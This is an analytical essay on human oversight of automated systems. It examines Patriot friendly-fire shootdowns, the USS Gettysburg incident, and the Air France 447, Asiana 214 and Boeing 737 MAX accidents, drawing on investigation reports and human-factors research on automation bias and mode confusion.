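Software that correctly identified 99.9% of friendly flights would still produce four false alarms for every true one. In the war, Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes, although they fired on only about one friendly flight in 20,000. These figures are only a rough check on the software, which may have mislabelled other flights that crews did not fire on. Each flight also passed many radars, and the task force put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. With two million observations, an error rate of one in a million is enough to produce two false alarms.

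A 20% chance that the alarm is real may still justify firing. If the only choices are to fire or do nothing, firing is better when a real missile would do more than four times the harm of destroying a friendly aircraft. A missile that could kill many soldiers might meet that test. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could also have spent part of their minute watching the track.

Checking a classification helps only if it brings new evidence. Suppose IFF fails on 5% of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles never reply. Silence is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft, so it should raise a 20% chance that the track is a missile to 83%. However, the Patriot software already used the lack of an IFF reply to classify tracks, and the RAF board found that a reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the Tornado's classification. If the 20% estimate already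 takes the silence into account, a crew that queries the jet again and hears nothing has learned almost nothing, but may feel that it has confirmed the threat.

The same applies to agreement from a second battery. If two batteries made errors independently, each on one friendly flight in a thousand, their agreement would raise the chance of a real missile from 20% to more than 99%. If the same interference or classification rules caused both to make the same error, their agreement would add little. In Central Command's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, operators seem to have treated each other's reports as independent.

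### Separating the causes

Central Command blamed the Tornado's misidentification on a failure of the aircraft's IFF. The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, several of them on the ground, and did not rank them.

The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Engineers had based them on the many types of missile available worldwide, and a jet descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, however, a battery might fail to recognise a missile that intelligence officers did not know Iraq had. The rules of engagement added no protection, because they allowed a crew to fire in self-defence once a track had met the criteria.

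Identification failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF passed a check before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. They thought a power supply had probably failed, and some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for flying home without IFF, but could follow them only if they knew it had failed. The Patriot battery did not have the codes loaded for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The task force found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war as a whole, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

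The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked links to other units because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended more on their own screen. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the jet, and that poor links might also explain the missing codes. In the F/A-18 case, however, the links worked and spread a mistake. For this reason, the task force wanted air defence systems to be able to compare tracks from different sensors as well as communicate. It found that they were a long way from being able to make such comparisons.

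Automatic operation played a different part in each loss. The task force described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The software misclassified the Tornado, but the crew decided to launch. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss is the only one in which the automation also launched without anyone intending it to.

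Training affected how crews responded to the system's label. According to the RAF board, the Army trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board considered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats instead of the threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. The crew's trust was miscalibrated, but it matched what the Army had taught them. It is less clear that they showed automation bias, because that requires contrary evidence to be available, and their screen and IFF query both indicated a missile.

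### Why a human veto can fail

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that he was also worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". The laboratory's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

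Hawley argues that the operator's job contains a contradiction. Designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, and then ask a person to notice when the machine is wrong. To do that, the operator has to understand how the software produces its results and know enough about the battle to see when one doesn't fit. Someone who mostly watches a screen gets little practice at either and finds it hard to stay alert. When the machine makes one of its rare mistakes, an operator without that expertise has no grounds to object and approves its recommendation. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

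Suppose an operator approves 99% of the real alarms and 95% of the false ones. With four false alarms for each real one, the battery will fire on 3.8 friendly aircraft per real missile, compared with 4 if the operator had no veto. The veto prevents only one mistaken launch in twenty.

Hawley and colleagues say an operator has positive human control only if the decision to fire or hold fire results from conscious problem-solving, not from going along with the machine. Hawley says the military never clearly defined its own requirement for positive human control, and that developers and commanders often treated it as met if somebody was sitting at the console. The Pentagon's exemption of supervised defensive weapons from senior review is hard to justify if supervision means only that somebody is at the console.

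Laboratory work supports part of the argument, particularly the experiments in which people with other tasks missed failures of steady automation. The two shootdowns are weaker evidence, because nobody knows what a more expert crew would have done. An expert in the position of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have known that broad criteria could fit a descending jet, and waited for the track to change, but would still have had about a minute, no direct link to headquarters and no IFF reply. Hawley accepts that training has limits. He calls reliable supervision of complex automation an unreasonable expectation in many respects, and is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job.

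His team made two main recommendations in October 2004: redefine the operators' role so that their oversight is real, and reconsider how much expertise the job requires. The Defense Science Board likewise recommended giving operators more awareness and control of engagements, and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed. Hawley's later remedies are more detailed:

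- Crews should begin from the assumption that the system can be wrong, and build trust through experience of when it works and when it needs checking.
- Training should use hard cases and give feedback on decisions. Hawley criticises rote drills, which can make a crew as inflexible as the software.
- Developers should try out prototypes with expert operators while there is still time to change the design. Hawley says that most serious evaluation comes just before a formal milestone, when changes are expensive.

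The last point puts some of the responsibility on the people who buy and write the software. *Machine Failing* (2024) takes a similar view. It uses the Patriot losses as one of four cases to support its theory of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

Hawley thinks automatic fire is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on checking each one could be overwhelmed. But the mode is all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the software does, and he objects to using it in crowded airspace.

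### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, made the first change. After the F/A-18 loss, it barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so in practice the order ended Patriot's role in the war. The batteries launched nothing more, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at them. The restriction prevented further mistakes, but it would probably also have prevented many justified launches. This was disuse imposed by commanders, although a temporary ban may have been sensible while nobody understood the fault. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

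The Army then added further oversight to firing decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors now encourage trainees to question the system's classifications and show them how. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that the system is not always right.

Other changes were smaller or did not happen. As of 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened training and had mostly added new material to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script. Hawley had warned about automatic mode for years before the war, so he is partly judging whether the Army took his advice, but the recurring test incidents are better evidence than his general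 impression of the training. The task force called for changes to the displays in 2005. *Raytheon's new Patriot missile software is more first-person shooter, less 'Pong'* (Defense News, 2018) described a redesign by the manufacturer as the control system's first new look in decades.

### USS Gettysburg

On December 22, 2024, the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for another cruise missile. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives details from the Navy's investigation. Both people aboard ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and that missile passed one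 or two plane lengths behind it.

As with the Tornado, people were relying on identification equipment that they did not know had failed. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently in several ways. If the sailors on watch had known, they could have disregarded the absence of a friendly signal. The data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions had also dropped out repeatedly. The cruiser had kept its radar coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

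The override also failed, as the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls for a ceasefire. The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders realized what was about to happen too late to use it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The cruiser's captain decided to shoot, and the investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The published findings do not attribute the shootdown to automatic firing or excessive trust in the ship's combat system. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little training together, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's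 term for crew members speaking up against a mistake. The *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

The Navy found that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected other ships besides the *Gettysburg*. It has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the combat system and begun 15 training initiatives. Software repairs should make a missing IFF reply more informative when the system works, but sailors will still need to know when it isn't working.

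### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

Public evidence from the 2026 war with Iran does not yet establish another case in which a missile battery's automation contributed to the loss of a friendly aircraft. Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait on March 2, local time, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, which might suggest a ground battery. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* noted that neither government had publicly confirmed which weapon was responsible.

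A US F-16 crashed on December 4 after drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Toropin (2026) in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The full investigation was still under way two days later.

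## Air France 447 and Asiana 214: crews that misread the automation's mode

In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 loss, an order to ready the launchers was fatal because the officer who gave it did not have the batteries' mode in mind. Human factors researchers call this mode confusion, meaning that an operator acts as if the automation were in one mode when it is in another. It may also have contributed to two airliner accidents. In 2009 the pilots of Air France flight 447 stalled an Airbus A330 after its computers had dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. In 2013 the pilots of Asiana flight 214 let a Boeing 777 become dangerously slow on approach. They expected the automatic throttle to hold the speed, but it was in a mode that did not.

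### Airbus control laws

The pilot of an A330 moves a sidestick, which sends electrical signals to computers that move the control surfaces. The rule that converts the pilot's input into movement is called a control law. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, explains how the aircraft's control laws differ. The most important difference concerns the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.

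| Control law | Moving the stick forward or back | Moving the stick sideways | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Commands how sharply the flight path curves up or down | Commands a rate of roll | The computers keep the angle of attack below the stall, even with the stick fully back |
| Alternate 2 | As in normal law | Moves the roll surfaces directly | None, only a warning |
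| Direct | Moves the surfaces directly | Moves the surfaces directly | None, only a warning |

Alternate law is a degraded mode that the computers switch to when they lose data they need for normal law. A pilot can rely on an A330 not to stall in normal law, but relying on this in alternate law is overtrust. The pilot can feel little difference between the two, because the aircraft responds to fore-and-aft inputs in almost the same way. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot has to pull back harder to hold altitude as the speed falls. The A330 in alternate law doesn't require this, so with too little thrust it can slow down and stall without any movement of the stick.

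### The last four minutes of Air France 447

Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three pitot probes, tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them, and the speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60.

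| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The control law changes to alternate 2, and the pilot flying begins to pull the nose up |
| 5 to 8 seconds | The stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display becomes valid again, at 223 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
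| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft fully stalled |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people aboard |

The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. When the continuous stall warning began, he selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell at roughly 10,000 feet per minute, with its nose still above the horizon.

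The loss of airspeed data did not make the stall inevitable. Investigators found in a simulation that the aircraft would have rolled gradually if the pilot had not touched the controls, but that its pitch and altitude would have changed little. Neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, in which the crew switches off the automatic systems and sets a known combination of pitch and thrust that keeps the aircraft at a safe speed even when the crew cannot read the airspeed.

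### Missing, unnoticed and misleading information

The cockpit displayed no message that the measured airspeeds disagreed. A check in the flight control computers, designed to detect several blocked probes, had triggered the change to alternate law, but the central message screen listed only consequences, such as this change and the loss of the autopilot. The pilots had to work out the cause from a rapidly changing list of apparently separate failures. They also had no display of the angle of attack, and the band that normally marks the stall speed on the speed scale had disappeared because the computers had rejected the speed data. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his sidestick.

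The pilots had other information but did not use it effectively. Their instruments showed pitch and altitude throughout. The message about alternate law included the words "PROT LOST", for lost protections. The copilot who was not flying read part of the message aloud, so he had seen the name of the mode. Nothing on the recording shows that either copilot concluded that the aircraft could now stall. The stall warning, a synthetic voice saying "stall" followed by a cricket sound, ran for 54 seconds, and the airframe shook, but neither copilot mentioned the warning or the shaking.

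The BEA could not establish whether the crew failed to hear the stall warning or heard it and did not believe it. An altitude alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds, and people under heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear. The crew may have chosen full thrust in response to the stall warning, since stall drills at low altitude called for it.

The flight director, which displays two crossed bars showing how to steer to follow a chosen path, gave misleading guidance. It needs two valid airspeeds, so its bars vanished when the probes froze. They reappeared automatically whenever two speeds agreed again, whereas the autopilot would have stayed off until a pilot pressed a button. When the bars returned during the climb, the flight director had switched from holding cruise altitude to targeting a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, about the aircraft's rate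 at the time, and later 1,400 feet per minute. The bars were therefore indicating a climb when the continuous stall warning began. The pilot kept the nose close to the position they indicated, though this doesn't prove he was following them.

He may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. The message screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, and as the probes thawed, an arrow on his speed display probably indicated acceleration. Pilots had learned to associate shaking with flying too fast, although in an A330 it occurs only near a stall. Almost a minute after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression they "have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

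The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had stalled. Sensors cannot measure the angle of attack reliably in very slow air, so to avoid false alarms, the designers disabled the warning when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. In the stall, the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees and the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he then pulled the nose up, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. By then, recovery may already have been impossible.

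### How other crews responded

To find out how unusual this crew was, investigators studied 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time. None of the crews appears to have carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure, and four did not recognise that their airspeed readings were unreliable. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and many pilots interviewed about similar events said they had thought the warning inconsistent with the situation. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

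Crews therefore commonly doubted the stall warning and did not use the procedure, but the sustained climb was uncommon. The comparison covers only events with enough recorded data, and most were short. It is still a good reason not to attribute the whole accident to the character of two pilots. It also counts against blaming the displays alone, since other crews with similar displays kept control.

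Mode confusion plausibly contributed. The pilot flying may have shared the common belief that an Airbus cannot stall, which would have made the stall warning seem absurd. The investigators list this belief as a possible factor, alongside surprise, turbulence and his earlier wish to climb above the clouds. His trust in the aircraft may have been justified during the thousands of hours he and his colleagues had flown in normal law, but not during the four minutes after the aircraft left it.

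The crew's training had not prepared them for this situation. All three pilots had practised the unreliable airspeed procedure in a simulator, but the exercise was set just after take-off, in normal law and without any alarms. The copilots had practised stalls at low altitude, when they knew a stall was coming. Neither had practised flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that sets off the stall warning.

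Airbus, Air France and regulators knew about the icing. They worked on better probes, and Air France fitted the first set to one of its aircraft two days before the accident. In the meantime, they relied on the procedure to keep the risk acceptable and did not notice that crews were not using it. Existing reports could have corrected the manufacturer's badly calibrated assumption about what pilots would do.

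French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally liable for the AF447 crash. A lower court acquitted both companies in 2023, finding some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by acting sooner on known risks, including icing and inadequate training. Airbus announced an appeal to France's highest court in *AF447 Flight* (2026). The appeal court's finding that the companies were solely responsible is a legal judgment and doesn't contradict the investigators' finding that the pilots'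 inputs caused the stall.

### Asiana 214

On July 6, 2013, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). No equipment had failed, and the weather was clear. The pilots were making a visual approach with an autothrottle, which adjusts engine thrust automatically.

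The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend faster. He chose the autopilot's "flight level change" mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has selected. The crew had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013* reports that this put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, and that none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

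In HOLD, the autothrottle stays on but leaves the levers where the pilot put them. Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the accident, explains that pilots of older models had to disengage the autothrottle to change thrust temporarily, a step that HOLD removed. HOLD also suits a flight level change, in which the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. But once the pilot had disconnected the autopilot, neither system was controlling speed, and the engines stayed at idle.

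The pilot flying had long experience of the Airbus A320 but was still training on the 777. He told investigators he expected the autothrottle to add thrust before the aircraft became too slow. It would have done so in most circumstances, even if a pilot had switched it off, but not in HOLD mode.

When the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors are off, the 777's autothrottle returns to controlling speed. Some Asiana crews therefore switched both flight directors off and on again during certain approaches, an informal practice that the 777 manuals did not mention. This would have restored speed control on Flight 214. According to the NTSB, the pilot flying asked for the flight directors to be off, but the two were never off at the same moment, so the autothrottle remained in HOLD.

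At about 500 feet, when the airline's rules required a stable approach, the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines at idle. The monitoring pilot did not call out "speed" until 90 feet, when the airspeed was 110 knots instead of the 137 the crew had selected. He added full thrust, but the engines needed several seconds to respond.

On Asiana 214, the main cockpit displays showed both the word HOLD and the falling airspeed, so making the current mode visible is not always enough. BEA had similarly said of Air France 447 that reading mode labels under stress is neither instinctive nor natural. A label also helps only a pilot who knows what it implies, and a pilot could easily misread HOLD to mean that the system is holding the speed.

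The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's handling of the descent, including their failure to monitor airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing. It also cited the automation's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate descriptions of it as contributing factors. Its acting chairman said the crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014) reports. Asiana argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep them fast enough, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB and Asiana can both be right, because poor documentation may have made the belief reasonable, but the pilots still had an airspeed display and a duty to watch it.

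### Does more automation make its failure harder to handle?

Air France 447 and Asiana 214 cannot show whether automation makes pilots worse when they are most needed. Both accidents fit that popular argument, but they leave out the flights on which automation prevented a mistake.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It ranked systems by their degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of a task and takes over later stages of it. The stages run from collecting and analysing information to choosing an action and carrying it out. When the automation worked, people using more automated systems performed better and usually had less work. When it failed, they performed worse, and they also understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when the automation went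 from analysing information to choosing actions.

Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that designers face a trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. Overall safety also depends on how often the automation fails, so their result does not mean that more automation is less safe overall. Suppose that greater automation at an invented airline cuts accidents caused by routine errors from 10 to 2 per million flights, but raises the share of automation failures that end in an accident from 10% to 50%.

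| Automation failures per million flights | Accidents with less automation | Accidents with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 20 | 52 |

When failures are rare, the more automated aircraft is safer even though its crews handle failures five times as badly. The same figures explain why accidents in highly automated aircraft so often look like failures to take over. At 10 failures per million flights, mishandled failures account for 5 of the 7 accidents.

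Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the trade-off applies to complex workplaces. Most of the 18 experiments used simplified laboratory tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted pattern. Real operators work in teams, know the plant well and follow procedures, any of which could protect them when automation fails. Conditions in a nuclear plant also usually change more slowly than in an aircraft near a stall.

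This is a serious challenge to applying a laboratory average to every control room, but weaker evidence that the effect doesn't exist, because professional crews are scarce and an experiment with few of them can miss a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also object that "degree of automation" puts very different systems on one scale. The two accidents support that objection. Air France 447's crew abruptly lost several functions, whereas Asiana 214's autothrottle worked as designed. A less automated A330 would not have shown its crew why the airspeeds had vanished. A simpler 777 autothrottle that added thrust in every mode might have been more automatic.

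### Manual flying skill

Pilots who seldom fly by hand might lose the skill to do so. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose attention wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse at those tasks.

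Manual flying skills suffer when pilots get too little practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann, in *Flying the Needles* (2016), had 126 airline pilots fly a manual approach in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice seemed to matter more than total experience. The difference may partly reflect other factors, such as age or fatigue, but the experiment supports regular practice. Practice on a normal approach would have helped the Asiana crew more than the Air France crew, who had to fly under an unfamiliar control law at an altitude where airline pilots almost never fly by hand.

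The NTSB recommended that Asiana give its pilots more manual flying, in training and on ordinary flights, and reinforce the callouts that crews make when they change automation settings. The Federal Aviation Administration had urged all US airlines to promote manual flying six months before the accident. Its 2022 circular on flightpath management advises airlines to set policies for when pilots should fly by hand, and to train them to manage automation and monitor the aircraft's path. Manual flight in busy airspace can increase the other pilot's workload, so the useful policy is to practise it when conditions are easy.

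### Training for upsets and surprises

Upset training teaches pilots to avoid and recover from stalls, extreme attitudes and other departures from normal flight. Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to use a simulator to practise full stalls, recovery from upsets and manual flight without reliable airspeed. European rules added upset training to airline courses in 2016. Since December 2019, new airline pilots in Europe have also taken an advanced course that includes at least three hours in an aeroplane, because a simulator cannot fully reproduce the forces or fear that pilots experience in an upset.

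Practising a manoeuvre does not ensure that a pilot will recognise when to use it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on stalls, wind shear and engine failures. The pilots responded promptly and consistently when the events occurred as they did in training, but more slowly and with much more variation when the same events came unexpectedly. A crew can therefore pass every scheduled test and still be unprepared for an unexpected fault.

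Varied, unpredictable practice seems to help pilots respond to surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots to handle control problems in a simulator. One group knew what was coming, while the other practised the same skills in an unpredictable order and in varied circumstances. The second group did better in a later surprise test. The study tested only twenty pilots, once, shortly after training, so it cannot show how long the benefit lasts or whether it prevents accidents. Fatal airliner stalls are too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether the training prevents them.

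After the Flight 447 accident, Air France added simulator sessions on high-altitude flight in alternate law, approaches to a stall and landing without airspeed readings. BEA asked European regulators to include surprise in training and to make simulators reproduce abnormal situations better. Instructors have to vary the faults from year to year, because pilots talk to each other and a fault they expect won't surprise them.

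### Changing the displays

The French investigators also recommended that regulators study or require changes to the cockpit:

- a dedicated message when the computers detect the underlying speed problem;
- an angle-of-attack display, and a visual stall warning to accompany the sound;
- a stall warning that works better at very low measured speeds;
- flight director bars that disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning, and a review of whether a pilot should have to switch them back on.

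These proposals address specific gaps in what the Air France crew could see, and the icing experiment with instructor pilots gives some reason to expect that showing how uncertain a system is would help. The proposals still need testing with crews who are surprised and under a heavy workload. An angle-of-attack gauge would have shown more than 40 degrees in the stall, but it would have helped only a pilot who looked at it and knew that a few degrees is normal in cruise.

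The Asiana accident showed that the automation needed to change as well as the display. The NTSB recommended that Boeing develop a modification to help keep its wide-body aircraft above a safe minimum speed in every phase of flight. Removing the exception would make the pilots' simple expectation correct. This can be better than teaching thousands of pilots to remember a rare mode, provided the new function does not add thrust when a pilot has good reason to keep it low.

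## Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function that was hard to override

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down when it should have done nothing, unlike on Asiana 214, where the pilots waited for help from a function that was not going to act. The 737 MAX function continued until the crew stopped it. Two crews failed to stop it permanently, and their planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crews had an override within reach, a pair of switches on the console between the pilots.

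### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, in redesigned housings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found early in the design that these changes tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that countered this tendency by moving the horizontal stabiliser.

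The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle (trim it) with thumb switches so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. The column moves the elevators, smaller surfaces at the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevators.

MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a limit that varied with speed. The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, according to slides from SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches. If the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started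 again. If the sensor was stuck at a false high reading, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and extended it to low speeds during flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, later examined the certification. In the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), its chair wrote that MCAS had changed from a relatively benign system into a much more aggressive one. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of the software versions that followed the change.

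### Lion Air 610

An overhauled sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read 21 degrees too high, an error that testing after the overhaul had missed. On the flight before the accident, the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and kept shaking all the way to Jakarta. His airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew trimmed it back several times before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew completed the flight by trimming manually.

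After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. Nobody logged the shaking column or the crew's use of the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. Indonesian investigators, whose findings the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, concluded that this omission made it harder for the mechanics and the next crew to deal with the fault.

That crew took off on October 29 with the same sensor and got the same warnings. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. After two MCAS activations, the crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it worked only with the flaps up. They had no information telling them that extending the flaps was a second override, and they retracted them. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew trimmed against each activation,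 but only partly against the last few, and never used the cut-out switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

### Ethiopian 302

On November 7, 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to expand the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The expanded procedure covered repeated nose-down trim caused by a false sensor reading, and required crews to set the switches to cut-out and leave them there. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, so it was relying on crews to use the override.

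Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The times in this table come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). One unit of stabiliser trim is about one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim.

| Minutes and seconds after the sensor failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The left sensor's reading jumps, eventually reaching 74.5 degrees; the captain's column starts shaking |
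| 0:39 | The autopilot engages at the captain's third attempt |
| 1:01 | The captain orders the flaps up |
| 1:12 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 1:16 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds and moves the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 |
| 1:30 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 1:38 | MCAS activates again; the captain interrupts it and trims back to 2.3 units |
| 1:54 | The crew cuts out the electric trim |
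| 2:37 | The overspeed warning sounds at 340 knots |
| about 4:30 | The electric trim is working again; the crew makes two brief nose-up inputs |
| 4:37 | MCAS activates for the last time and moves the stabiliser to 1 unit |
| 5:00 | The recordings end |

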